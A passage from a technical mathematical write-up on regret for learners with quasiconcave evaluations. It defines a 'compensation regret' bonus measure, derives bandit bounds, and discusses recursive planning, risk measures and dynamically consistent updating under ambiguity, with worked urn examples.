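A gap in value is a poor guide to how much a learner would need to catch up. In the running example, (1, 0) is worth 1/3, which is 1/6 less than a sure 1/2. But adding 1/6 to both payoffs raises the value only to 0.444, and reaching 1/2 requires adding a bonus of 1/4 to both. Measuring regret by this bonus instead of the gap removes much of the trouble with averaging. We derive the definitions and proofs in the next five subsections from the properties of evaluations, not from the literature on regret, although economists and financial mathematicians have used similar ones for other purposes.

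### The smallest sufficient bonus

Let t* be the best value that any available policy attains under a hypothesis, and let φ be the payoff profile of the learner's policy. The *compensation regret* of φ is the smallest sure bonus ε ≥ 0 for which

I(φ + ε) ≥ t*.

For now, suppose that payoffs can be any real numbers. Suppose also that I is normalised, quasiconcave and *upper semicontinuous*, which means that for every t the profiles worth at least t form a closed set. A large enough bonus always exists, because a profile whose payoffs are all at least t* is worth at least t*.

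The bonus is an amount of utility, and rescaling I by a strictly increasing function g does not change it. Since g(I(φ + ε)) ≥ g(t*) exactly when I(φ + ε) ≥ t*, the same bonuses suffice on both scales. This holds even if g jumps at t*, although such a jump can keep ordinary regret from vanishing. Compensation regret also makes sense for some agents without certainty equivalents. The bettor who compares worst payoffs first and uses best payoffs only to break ties has no certainty equivalent for (1, 0), but if the best option is a sure 0.2, a bonus of 0.2 compensates the bettor for holding (1, 0) instead.

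Compensation regret, the smallest sufficient bonus, is also the distance from φ to the nearest profile as good as the best policy, measured by the state where their payoffs differ most. If some profile ψ is worth at least t* and differs from φ by at most ε in every state, then φ + ε is at least as high as ψ in every state. It is therefore also worth at least t*, so a bonus of ε is enough.

### A concave evaluation built from one level

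Define a new evaluation by

J(φ) = t* + sup{c : I(φ − c) ≥ t*}.

Theiterm c is a sure amount that one can subtract from φ and still leave it as good as the best policy. If φ falls short of t*, c is negative and represents a bonus. Because I is normalised, J(φ) always lies between the lowest and highest payoffs of φ, so a sure payoff of k has J equal to k.

*J is monotone.* If φ is nowhere below ψ, any amount one can take from ψ can also come out of φ.

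J is translation invariant, meaning that adding k to every payoff raises J by k. This holds because one can take c from φ exactly when one can take c + k from φ + k.

*J is concave.* Suppose φ − c and ψ − d are both worth at least t*. Their mixture with weights λ and 1 − λ is λφ + (1−λ)ψ minus the sure amount λc + (1−λ)d, and by quasiconcavity it is also worth at least t*. So J(λφ + (1−λ)ψ) is at least t* + λc + (1−λ)d. Letting c and d approach their highest values gives J(λφ + (1−λ)ψ) ≥ λJ(φ) + (1−λ)J(ψ).

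J(φ) is at least t* exactly when I(φ) ≥ t*. If I(φ) ≥ t*, then c = 0 qualifies, so J(φ) ≥ t*. Conversely, if J(φ) ≥ t*, then I(φ + δ) ≥ t* for every δ > 0. The profiles worth at least t* form a closed set, so letting δ → 0 gives I(φ) ≥ t*.

If I(φ) < t*, then the compensation regret of φ is t* − J(φ). Substituting ε = −c in the definition of J turns the highest c into the lowest ε with I(φ + ε) ≥ t*. This ε can't be negative, because I is monotone and I(φ) < t*.

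The fourth property can fail without upper semicontinuity. Suppose an agent values a pair of nonnegative payoffs at their average if both are positive, and at 0 if either is 0. Then (0.6, 0) is worth 0, but any positive bonus raises its value above 0.3. With t* = 0.3, J(0.6, 0) is 0.3 and the compensation regret is 0 as a limit, although the agent considers (0.6, 0) much worse than a sure 0.3.

A policy that maximises J also maximises I. The best policy under I has a J of at least t*, so any policy that maximises J does too. By the fourth property, that policy's value under I is also at least t*.

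The proof of concavity uses quasiconcavity only at the level t*. J shares one level set with I, the set of profiles worth at least t*, and its other level sets are this one shifted up or down by a sure amount. J is monotone and translation invariant, so it has a Lipschitz constant of 1, even if I is not Lipschitz. On payoffs between 0 and 1, J is an infradistribution.

With finitely many states, J also has the form of a variational preference. For each distribution p, let s(p) be the lowest expected payoff under p among the profiles worth at least t*. These profiles form a closed convex set, so φ belongs to it exactly when E_p[φ] ≥ s(p) for every p. This gives

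J(φ) = min over p of E_p[φ] + (t* − s(p)).

The penalty t* − s(p) is never negative, because a sure t* is one of the profiles in the set.

### The running example at t* = 1/2

In the running example, a profile is worth at least 1/2 exactly when its worst expected payoff over state-1 probabilities from 1/4 to 3/4 is at least 1/2. Adding c to both payoffs adds c to this worst expected payoff, so J is maximin over that interval.

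| Profile | I | Gap below 1/2 | J | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2) | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| (3/4, 1/4) | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| (1, 0) | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.200 |

The profile (3/4, 1/4) lies midway between (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 0). Its bonus equals the average of their bonuses, but its value gap is larger than the average of their value gaps.

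### From bonuses back to values

If I has a Lipschitz constant L, taking back a bonus of ε lowers the value by at most L·ε. Since φ + ε is worth at least t* when ε is the compensation regret,

t* − I(φ) ≤ L × (compensation regret of φ).

A bound on compensation regret therefore gives a bound on regret in certainty equivalents. The converse requires the value to rise at some minimum rate as the bonus grows. In the running example, a bonus of k raises the value by 2k/(2 + |x − y|). If the original payoffs are between 0 and 1, this increase is between 2k/3 and k, so the bonus is between 1 and 1.5 times the value gap.

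No such limit holds for the evaluation in the previous section that averages the two payoffs up to a value of 0.49 and, above that value, uses only the lower one. With t* = 1/2, (1, 0) has a value gap of only 0.01 but needs a bonus of 1/2. This explains why the learner that took (1, 0) instead of (1/2, 1/2) in 2% of rounds lost so much more over the whole game than its round-by-round gaps suggested. Its bonuses average 0.01 per round, which is also the bonus its average profile needs.

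In general, compensation regret is max(t* − J, 0). Since J is concave, this is a convex function of the profile, so the average profile needs a bonus no larger than the average of the rounds' bonuses. A bound of order √T on the sum of these bonuses therefore carries over to the whole game, without the square-root loss that can occur with value gaps. Because J is concave, a learner can also average it over the hypotheses in a prior without coming to prefer unhedged policies.

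Errors in the estimated payoffs are also easy to handle. A cautious learner might judge an option by its worst value over all profiles within ε of its estimate φ. *Robust quasi-convex risk measures and applications* (Centrone, Hitaj and colleagues, 2026) studies worst cases of this kind and gives conditions under which they remain quasiconvex as measures of risk. If the learner allows every perturbation of up to ε, the worst profile is φ − ε, by monotonicity. The bonus for φ − ε exceeds the bonus for φ by at most ε, whatever the Lipschitz constant of I.

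### A learner that only compares profiles

This leads to a regret bound for the simplified bandit used earlier to study Lipschitz constants. Each of its K arms has a fixed payoff profile, and each pull gives a noisy reading of that profile. Let φ be an arm's true profile, φ̂ the average of n readings, and m a margin of about 1/√n that is larger than the error in every payoff. The learner adds m to all of each arm's estimated payoffs and plays the arm whose raised profile, φ̂ + m, ranks highest.

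The best arm's raised profile is nowhere below its true profile, so the highest-ranked raised profile is worth at least t*. For the arm the learner plays, φ̂ + m is nowhere above φ + 2m. So φ + 2m is also worth at least t*, and the round's compensation regret is at most 2m. Over T rounds, the total is at most about 4√(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. With four arms and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 800, or 0.08 per round.

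The learner only compares profiles, so it does not need t* or a numerical value for any profile. The bound does not require concavity or a Lipschitz constant, so it covers evaluations such as √(xy), for which regret in value can be of order T^(3/4). Quasiconcavity is needed only to convert the sum over rounds into a bound for the average profile.

The rate is better partly because compensation regret is a more lenient measure. In the earlier example with √(xy), the learner can't easily tell whether arm 1 is (1, 0) or (1, 0.01), and arm 2 gives a sure 0.05. An optimistic learner keeps playing arm 1 for a long time. If arm 1 is actually (1, 0), the value gap in each round is 0.05, but a bonus of only about 0.0025 is enough to compensate for it. Over 10,000 such rounds, the gaps total 500 and the bonuses total 25. The learner therefore has low compensation regret even though it keeps choosing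 an arm it values at 0 over one it values at 0.05.

### Earlier uses of level sets

J belongs to a class of constructions that describe an evaluation through its level sets. *Risk Preferences and their Robust Representation* (Drapeau and Kupper, 2012) gives the general theory in terms of risk. Translated to evaluations, its theorem starts with a convex set of profiles for each level t. The sets must shrink without jumps as t rises, and any profile that is nowhere below a member of a set must also belong to that set. The value of a profile is then the highest level whose set contains it. Every quasiconcave evaluation that satisfies a mild continuity condition at each level comes from exactly one such family of sets.

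Drapeau and Kupper also prove that an evaluation is translation invariant exactly when all its level sets are shifted copies of one another. In their interpretation, a regulator decides which positions are acceptable, and an institution whose position falls short must hold enough cash in reserve to make it acceptable. Compensation regret is the reserve a learner would need if the regulator accepted only positions as good as the best policy.

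The construction closest to J is in Haskell, Huang and Xu (2018), *Preference elicitation and robust optimization with multi-attribute quasi-concave choice functions*. For each level k, they define a convex risk measure as the smallest multiple of a fixed bundle that raises an option's value to k. If the bundle is a sure unit and k is t*, this measure equals t* − J. They keep the measures for all levels, which together recover the original evaluation exactly. J uses only one level, so it loses some of the ranking. To evaluate an option, they search for the highest level at which its risk is at most zero. Each step is a convex problem, even though the evaluation need not be concave.

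For ratios such as the running example, a standard method named after Werner Dinkelbach moves between levels faster. To maximise a ratio N/D with D positive, one guesses a value t, finds the option with the highest N − tD, and uses that option's ratio as the next guess. In the running example, N − tD is x + y − t(2 + |x − y|). This is twice the result of subtracting t from the worst expected payoff over the interval for level t, so each step is a maximin problem.

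Suppose the options are (1, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.6). Starting from t = 0, which means even odds, the first option has the higher expected payoff, 0.7 against 0.65. Its ratio is 0.538. At t = 0.538, the interval runs from 0.231 to 0.769, and the second option has the better worst case over it, 0.623 against 0.538. The second option's ratio is 0.619, and it is still the better option at t = 0.619, so t* is 0.619.

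In *New Measures for Performance Evaluation*, Cherny and Madan (2009) rate a trading position by how much stress it can withstand. *Dynamic Coherent Acceptability Indices and their Applications to Finance* (2010) restates their theorem, in which each level has a set of probability distributions and the sets grow with the level. A position's rating is the highest level at which its expected payoff is nonnegative under every distribution in that level's set. With the running example's intervals, a bet that wins 3 in state 1 and loses 1 in state 2 has a worst expected payoff of 1 − 2t at level t, so its rating is 1/2. Doubling the stakes leaves the rating unchanged, whereas a certainty equivalent depends on their size.

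Consumer theory calls the same construction the *benefit function*, which Luenberger studied in *Benefit functions and duality* (1992). Aparicio and Pastor define it in *Benefit function and individual preferences* (2012) as the largest multiple of a reference bundle that one can take from a consumer without lowering utility below a given threshold. With a sure unit as the reference bundle and t* as the threshold, it equals J − t*. Economists use it because they can add up benefits across consumers, much as a regret proof adds up shortfalls across rounds. Briec and Gardères write in *Generalized benefit functions and measurement of utility* (2004) that the function turns preferences into numbers with "some cardinal meaning".

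### Where J and I disagree

The same profiles are as good as the best policy under J as under I, but J may rank the others differently. In the table above, J ranks a sure 0.3 above (1, 0), while I ranks it below.

Aparicio and Pastor found the same problem with the benefit function. Their consumer has utility √(x₁x₂), the reference bundle is one unit of the first good, and the threshold is 1. The bundle (1, 9) has utility 3 and benefit 8/9, while (4, 1) has a lower utility, 2, but a higher benefit, 3. They prove that the utility and benefit rankings agree if adding the same multiple of the reference bundle to two equally good bundles always leaves them equally good. Drapeau and Kupper use a similar condition to determine whether a ranking has any translation-invariant representation. The running example does not satisfy this condition. There, (0.5, 0) is as good as a sure 0.2, but after adding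 0.4 to every payoff, the first is worth 0.52 and the second 0.6, so no translation-invariant J can reproduce the whole ranking.

In the running example, the disagreement is limited. Each option's bonus is between 1 and 1.5 times its value gap. If J ranks φ above ψ, the bonus of φ is at most that of ψ, so the value gap of φ is at most 1.5 times that of ψ. A learner that follows J may choose the worse of two poor options, but its regret still vanishes if its regret under J does.

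J also depends on t*, which depends on the available policies and the length of the game. Suppose the best value is 1/2, and then a policy that guarantees 0.8 becomes available. The interval widens from 0.25–0.75 to 0.1–0.9, and J(1, 0) drops from 0.25 to 0.1. So J now ranks (1, 0) below a sure 0.2 instead of above it, although neither option has changed and I(1, 0) is still 1/3.

A small error in t* matters little in the running example, where changing t* by 0.02 changes J by at most 0.01 for payoffs between 0 and 1. It matters much more for the evaluation that changes its rule at 0.49. There, J is the average payoff when t* = 0.49 but the lowest payoff when t* = 0.5, so the value of (1, 0) falls from 0.5 to 0. If a longer game lets the best policy improve from 0.49 to 0.5, J changes in the same way.

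### When the bonus exceeds the payoff range

The regret theorems assume rewards between 0 and 1, but adding a bonus of 1/4 to (1, 0) gives (1.25, 0.25), so one has to extend I to payoffs above 1. The formula for the running example can't be used for all such payoffs because it isn't always monotone. It assigns 2 to (2, 2) but only 1.5 to (4, 2). The two linear inequalities for level 1/2 remain monotone for all payoffs, and they give the bonus of 1/4.

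Another extension treats every payoff above 1 as 1. Under it, (1, 0) needs a bonus of 1/3, because the bonus adds nothing to the first payoff and (1, 1/3) is worth 1/2. No monotone extension requires a bonus above 1/3, because each payoff in (4/3, 1/3) is at least as high as in (1, 1/3). No quasiconcave extension requires a bonus below 1/4. If a smaller bonus sufficed, some mixtures of the resulting profile with (1/2, 1/2) would have payoffs between 0 and 1 but be worth less than 1/2 under the original formula, which would violate quasiconcavity. The compensation regret of (1, 0) is therefore between 1/4 and 1/3 under any monotone, quasiconcave extension.

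The bandit argument above works with the second extension. Before comparing the arms, the learner replaces any raised payoff greater than 1 with 1, and the rest of the proof still holds.

### When J is not a credal set

In the running example, J is crisp, but for other evaluations it need not be. Take √(xy) with t* = 1/2. The lowest expected payoff among profiles worth at least 1/2 is √(p(1−p)), where p is the probability of state 1. So

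J(x, y) = min over p of px + (1−p)y + 1/2 − √(p(1−p)).

Here J(1, 0) is about 0.293. The minimum occurs at p = 0.146, where the expected payoff and the penalty are both about 0.146. Doubling the payoffs raises J to only 0.382, whereas a crisp evaluation would double.

Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds are for crisp hypotheses, where nature may use any distribution in the credal set. It is not obvious which distributions nature may use under a J with penalties. If nature may use any p with a finite penalty, every p is allowed, and (1, 0) guarantees only 0. If nature may use only distributions without a penalty, state 1 has probability 1/2, and (1, 0) earns 0.5 on average. Neither figure matches the 0.293 that J assigns to (1, 0). One could add the penalty for nature's choice to the learner's reward in each round, but the learner sees only outcomes, not p, so it can't calculate this total.

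Even a crisp J can be a strange description of what is possible. Suppose state 1 occurs in 90% of rounds over a long game. With t* = 1/2, the hypothesis behind J caps the probability of state 1 at 0.75, so these data are strong evidence against it, even though the original evaluation ruled out no probability. If the learner then gains access to a policy worth 0.8, the interval of allowed probabilities widens to 0.1–0.9 and the same data no longer count against the hypothesis. The learner's view of what nature can do would therefore depend on which policies are available.

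### Whether the new hypotheses are learnable

A learner can construct J without knowing which hypothesis is true, because each hypothesis has its own evaluation and its own best value. The learner can compute a J for each hypothesis before play starts, which requires solving one planning problem per hypothesis. It is then learning a class of concave hypotheses.

For evaluations like the running example, this class is learnable exactly when the original one is, because a bonus between 1 and 1.5 times the value gap goes to zero under every hypothesis if and only if the gap does. The substitution restates the problem in terms of evaluations for which infra-Bayesian theory has tools.

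Those tools may still not apply, because the robust-bandit theorems require a credal set for each arm from which nature can choose afresh in every round. A J that evaluates whole policies may have a credal set over complete histories, which need not split into a separate choice for each round. It is unknown which classes of quasiconcave hypotheses lead to a learnable class of J's, or when the √T rate holds for them beyond simple cases such as arms with fixed profiles.

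## Planning over many steps

An agent in a changing environment usually plans by working out the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it. This kind of planning does not require concave evaluations, but an agent without them loses other properties. The worked examples below and the arguments about quasiconcave evaluations follow from the definitions except where a source is cited.

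### A recursion for values

Let V(s) be the value of state s and γ the discount factor. The recursion is

V(s) = max over actions a of r(s, a) + γ·I(V; s, a),

where r is today's reward and I(V; s, a) evaluates the profile that lists the value of every possible next state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 − γ and the evaluations are normalised, values stay between 0 and 1.

Since V appears on both sides, the equation might have no solution or several. If two guesses for V differ by at most d in any state, and the evaluations have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, then substituting the guesses into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most γLd, because choosing the best action can't widen the gap. When γL is below 1, each substitution shrinks the gap, so the equation has exactly one solution, and repeated substitution converges to it from any starting guess. *On the Sample Complexity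 of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) uses this *contraction* argument for one family of risk measures. The argument doesn't require concavity, and cash subadditivity, which gives L = 1, is enough for every discount factor below 1.

Suppose a state gives no reward today, and tomorrow the agent will either still be there or have moved to an end state worth 1. Let γ be 0.9. With the running example as the evaluation, the state's value v satisfies v = 0.9(1 + v)/(3 − v), whose only solution between 0 and 1 is 0.6. Repeated substitution starting from 0 gives 0.3, 0.433, 0.503 and so on, converging to 0.6. If the evaluation is √(xy) instead, the equation becomes v = 0.9√v, which has two solutions, 0 and 0.81. This evaluation is concave, but its slope grows without bound near zero, so concavity doesn't guarantee a unique solution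 either.

### How errors build up

Suppose a learner plans over H steps without discounting and misjudges the value at each step by up to ε. The error at the last step is at most ε. One step earlier it is at most ε plus L times the later error, and so on back to the start, where the error can reach

ε·(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)).

For 20 steps, this is 20ε if L = 1 but about 187ε if L = 1.2. Discounting replaces L with γL, so a discount factor of γ = 0.9 reduces the 187ε to about 46ε.

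A similar product of constants appears in regret bounds. Liang and Luo (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz Dynamic Risk Measures*, study K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. The learner applies a risk measure at every step to the distribution of the next state's value. Regret is the whole-policy regret of each episode, added up over all episodes. Their bound is

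Õ(Σ_h M_h·L₁·L₂·…·L_(h−1)·√(S²AK)),

where M_h and L_h are Lipschitz constants of the risk measure at step h for two different distances between distributions. M_h limits the effect of errors in the estimated probabilities, and L_h carries errors in later values back by one step.

Liang and Luo regard translation invariance as intrinsic to risk measures, but the steps in their proof sketch use only monotonicity and the two Lipschitz inequalities. They report that earlier work by Xu, Gao and He used concavity to sharpen the bound for a family of concave risk measures, replacing the product of the L_h with its square root. If the learner averages over the worst half of outcomes at each of 20 steps, this reduces the factor from about a million to about a thousand. Liang and Luo's lower bound doesn't contain the product, so it remains open how much of this growth is unavoidable.

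The product grows even though an average over the worst half of outcomes has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the payoffs. This happens because a learner that explores by acting has little data about states it rarely reaches, so it can't keep the largest error small. The proof instead uses the average error over the states the learner visits, and a cautious evaluation can give a rare bad state much more weight than its probability.

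Ruszczyński and Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, prove a regret bound that grows exponentially with the number of steps H. One of their risk measures is the expected value of the worst of N randomly drawn next states. If the worst possible state has probability 0.01, it appears in at least one of two draws with probability 0.0199, so its weight is almost twice its probability. Over H − 1 transitions, the weight of a rare path can be almost N^(H−1) times its probability. The regret bound is Õ(d^(3/2)·H·N^(H−1)·√K), where d is the number of features that describe a state and action. With N = 2 and H = 20, the factor N^(H−1) is 524,288, even though these risk measures satisfy the counterparts of concavity and translation invariance.

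Mortensen and Talebi avoid this growth by giving the learner a simulator that can sample any state and action. They consider *optimised certainty equivalents*, which split a random payoff into a sure amount and a remainder, score the remainder with a utility function u, and choose the split with the highest total. If u is finite everywhere, the number of samples needed for a nearly optimal policy grows in proportion to the number of state–action pairs, up to logarithmic factors. When the objective is the average over the worst share τ of outcomes, the number of samples grows as 1/(τ²(1 − γ)⁶) and does not grow exponentially with the planning horizon.

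If u is minus infinity for some losses, they prove that no learner can guarantee a good policy from a finite number of samples. For example, if u is 0 for gains and minus infinity for losses, the evaluation is the lowest payoff that has positive probability. This evaluation has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in payoffs, so the recursion has a unique solution when the probabilities are known. But no finite sample can rule out a disastrous outcome that is rare enough. A learner therefore also needs the value to change continuously with the probabilities, which the contraction argument doesn't require.

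Another obstacle is that standard proofs split the learner's shortfall into a discounted sum of one-step errors, which fails when the recursion is nonlinear. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this problem but still gives a bound for one algorithm that grows as √T over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors, and contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor.

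In all of this work, each action has fixed transition probabilities that the learner can estimate. The bounds support stepwise planning with non-concave evaluations, but they don't cover an adversary who can change those probabilities.

### When recursion forces concavity

*Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2026) proves that two natural requirements exclude non-concave evaluations from the recursion. In its framework, one of finitely many shocks occurs in each period, and a plan specifies what the agent gets after every possible sequence of shocks. The agent ranks plans without uncertainty by discounted utility and evaluates all other plans recursively. The one-step evaluation is the same in every period, except in an extension that allows learning, where it can depend on past shocks.

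Their *monotonicity* axiom compares plans over complete histories. If one plan gives at least as good a stream as another under every infinite sequence of shocks, the agent must like the first plan at least as much as the second. Recursive preferences that satisfy this axiom have translation-invariant evaluations. If the agent is also uncertainty averse about whole plans, its preferences must be variational, so its evaluations are concave.

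The proof compares a plan with a delayed copy of itself. Suppose the agent gets a sure reward k today and starts the plan tomorrow. By the recursion, this is worth k plus γ times the plan's value. By monotonicity, the agent can also evaluate the delayed plan all at once, from its discounted total in each history, which is k plus γ times the original total. The sure k therefore adds exactly k to the value, whatever the plan. (To cover amounts that are large compared with the plan's stakes, the proof delays the plan by many periods.)

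To show what happens without translation invariance, we apply the running example to two plans that last two periods, with γ = 0.9 and two possible shocks tomorrow.

| Plan | Today | Tomorrow | Discounted totals | Recursive value | Value of the totals, evaluated once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 or 0 | 0.85 or 0.40 | 0.580 | 0.510 |
| B | 0 | 1 or 0.5 | 0.90 or 0.45 | 0.540 | 0.551 |

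Plan B has a higher total after either shock, but the recursive agent prefers plan A. In plan A, the sure reward comes before the agent evaluates the gamble, so it counts in full. In plan B, the sure reward is part of the profile the agent evaluates, and in the running example it adds less than its full amount to the profile's value.

The contraction argument needs only *one-step* monotonicity, meaning that raising the value of a possible next state never lowers today's value. The running example satisfies this condition and its recursion has a unique solution, even though the resulting preferences violate the axiom about complete histories.

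They also violate uncertainty aversion over plans. A sure 0.5 tomorrow has a recursive value of 0.45, and so does 0.15 today followed by 1 or 0 tomorrow. The even mixture of these plans pays 0.075 today and 0.75 or 0.25 tomorrow, and is worth only 0.435. If a one-step evaluation isn't concave, some choice of today's rewards produces an example like this. Uncertainty aversion over plans therefore requires the one-step evaluation to be concave, even without the monotonicity axiom. The axiom also requires translation invariance, which excludes some concave evaluations, such as the square-root bettor's.

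A non-concave learner that plans recursively must therefore give up

- the guarantee that it prefers a plan with a better outcome in every history, and
- the preference for hedging between whole plans, even if its one-step evaluation is quasiconcave.

It can still compute values by dynamic programming, and its later choices follow its plan.

### Evaluating whole policies in advance

An agent can keep both properties by applying a quasiconcave I once, to the total discounted reward that a policy earns in each complete history. Whole-policy regret requires only this. In the table above, such an agent prefers B to A.

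However, its later choices may depend on rewards it has already received. Suppose the running-example agent can choose between a gamble that pays 0.5 or 0 and a sure 0.15, with no discounting. If the agent has earned nothing so far, the gamble is worth 0.2, so it gambles. If it has already earned 0.4, gambling would bring its total to 0.9 or 0.4, which is worth 0.52, so it takes the sure 0.15 for a total of 0.55. Liang and Luo point out that risk measures applied once to total reward generally don't satisfy the usual kind of recursion, so finding the best policy can be hard even if the learner knows the environment.

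Under ambiguity, payoffs on branches that can no longer occur may matter too. Suppose urn B has a fixed number of red balls between 30 and 70, and someone draws two balls from it, replacing the first before drawing the second. A maximin agent holds a ticket that pays 1 if the two colours differ, and it may swap the ticket for a sure 0.4 after the first draw.

| After red | After black | Lowest expected payoff |
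|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | 0.42 |
| Keep | Swap | 0.33 |
| Swap | Keep | 0.33 |
| Swap | Swap | 0.40 |

The best plan is to keep the ticket whether the first ball is red or black. But suppose the agent sees a red ball first, applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in its credal set, and takes the new worst case. The chance that the second ball is black may be as low as 0.3, so the agent swaps. It also swaps after a first black ball, and ends up with 0.40 instead of 0.42.

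*Dynamic consistency* means that later choices follow the original plan. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) notes that maximin preferences lack it unless one restricts the credal set or the events the agent can learn about. One such restriction is *rectangularity*, which lets an adversary choose new odds at each step. In the urn example, the ticket would then be worth only 0.3 from the start, and the agent would plan to swap. Marinacci and colleagues generalise this condition to all translation-invariant evaluations. They require that evaluating a plan all at once give the same result as evaluating it one shock at a time.

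### Carrying payoffs from other branches

The infra-Bayesian update achieves dynamic consistency without rectangularity. When the agent observes an event, for each pair (m, b) in its infradistribution, it restricts the measure m to the histories that are still possible and increases the sure amount b by what its plan would have earned under m in the histories it has ruled out. It then shifts and rescales the values so that sure payoffs of 0 and 1 again have values 0 and 1. Shifting and rescaling don't affect its choices.

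Suppose the first ball is red, the agent had planned to keep the ticket after black, and the chance of red is p. The measure now has total mass p, and b is p(1 − p), the chance of drawing black and then red. Keeping the ticket adds another p(1 − p) to b, which gives a worst-case total of 0.42. Swapping adds 0.4p instead, which gives a worst-case total of 0.33. The agent therefore keeps the ticket, as planned. After rescaling, it acts as if 30 of the balls were red, and so values the ticket at 0.7.

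The same method works for quasiconcave evaluations. Let g be the plan's payoffs outside the observed event. The agent evaluates any continuation f by joining it to g and applying the original I. If one continuation ranks above another after the update, replacing the second by the first also improves the whole plan, so the agent has no reason to abandon an optimal plan. The updated evaluation is still quasiconcave, because mixing two continuations leaves g unchanged. In the economists' form, it is

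min over p of G(m_p(f) + b_p, p),

where m_p(f) is the contribution of the possible histories to the expected payoff under p, and b_p is the contribution of g. One number per distribution is still enough to summarise the lost branches, but the agent must also remember the original p, because G depends on it.

This update violates *consequentialism*, the principle that choices shouldn't depend on events that didn't happen. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) describes the conflict between consequentialism and dynamic consistency as fundamental, since in general no update rule can preserve both when choices are sensitive to ambiguity.

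*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2008) illustrates the conflict with an urn of 30 black balls and 60 balls that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on black to betting on red, but prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Suppose they learn before choosing that the ball isn't yellow. Both decisions are now between black and red, yet keeping to the original preferences means choosing black in the first case and red in the second. Maximin with no information about the 60 balls preserves both preferences if the learner still counts what each bet would have paid on yellow. Black is then worth 1/3 and red 0 in the first case, while black is worth 1/3 and red 2/3 in the second.

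Hanany and Klibanoff trace this way of updating to Mark Machina and David Schmeidler. They object that it can turn smooth or variational preferences into preferences of another kind. Infradistributions avoid this problem because they allow added constants and measures whose total mass isn't 1. The class of quasiconcave evaluations is also wide enough to avoid it.

Their alternative ignores payoffs on ruled-out events but lets the updated beliefs depend on the plan and the available options. They characterise the dynamically consistent rules of this kind for essentially all continuous, monotone preferences with a taste for hedging, including those that are only quasiconcave. After the update, some set of odds must both make the planned choice optimal among the remaining options and support the agent's new indifference curve at that choice. In one smooth example, an urn is equally likely to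 hold 20 or 40 red balls. After the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, Bayes' rule gives the 20-ball case a weight of 0.417. Their rule gives it 0.459 if the agent had planned to bet on black and 0.376 if it had planned to bet on "red or yellow".

For maximin, *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) applies Bayes' rule to only part of the credal set, and which part again depends on the choice problem. For example, after a first red ball, the agent with the two-colour ticket acts as if only the distribution with 30 red balls remained.

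The best plan can be hard to find even when the agent is dynamically consistent. If the agent plans to swap after black, the table shows that it should also swap after red, for a value of 0.40. Changing its choice on only one branch wouldn't improve this plan, but keeping the ticket on both would guarantee 0.42. The agent therefore can't always solve one branch at a time and may have to compare whole policies. With two options on each of 20 branches, there are more than a million policies.
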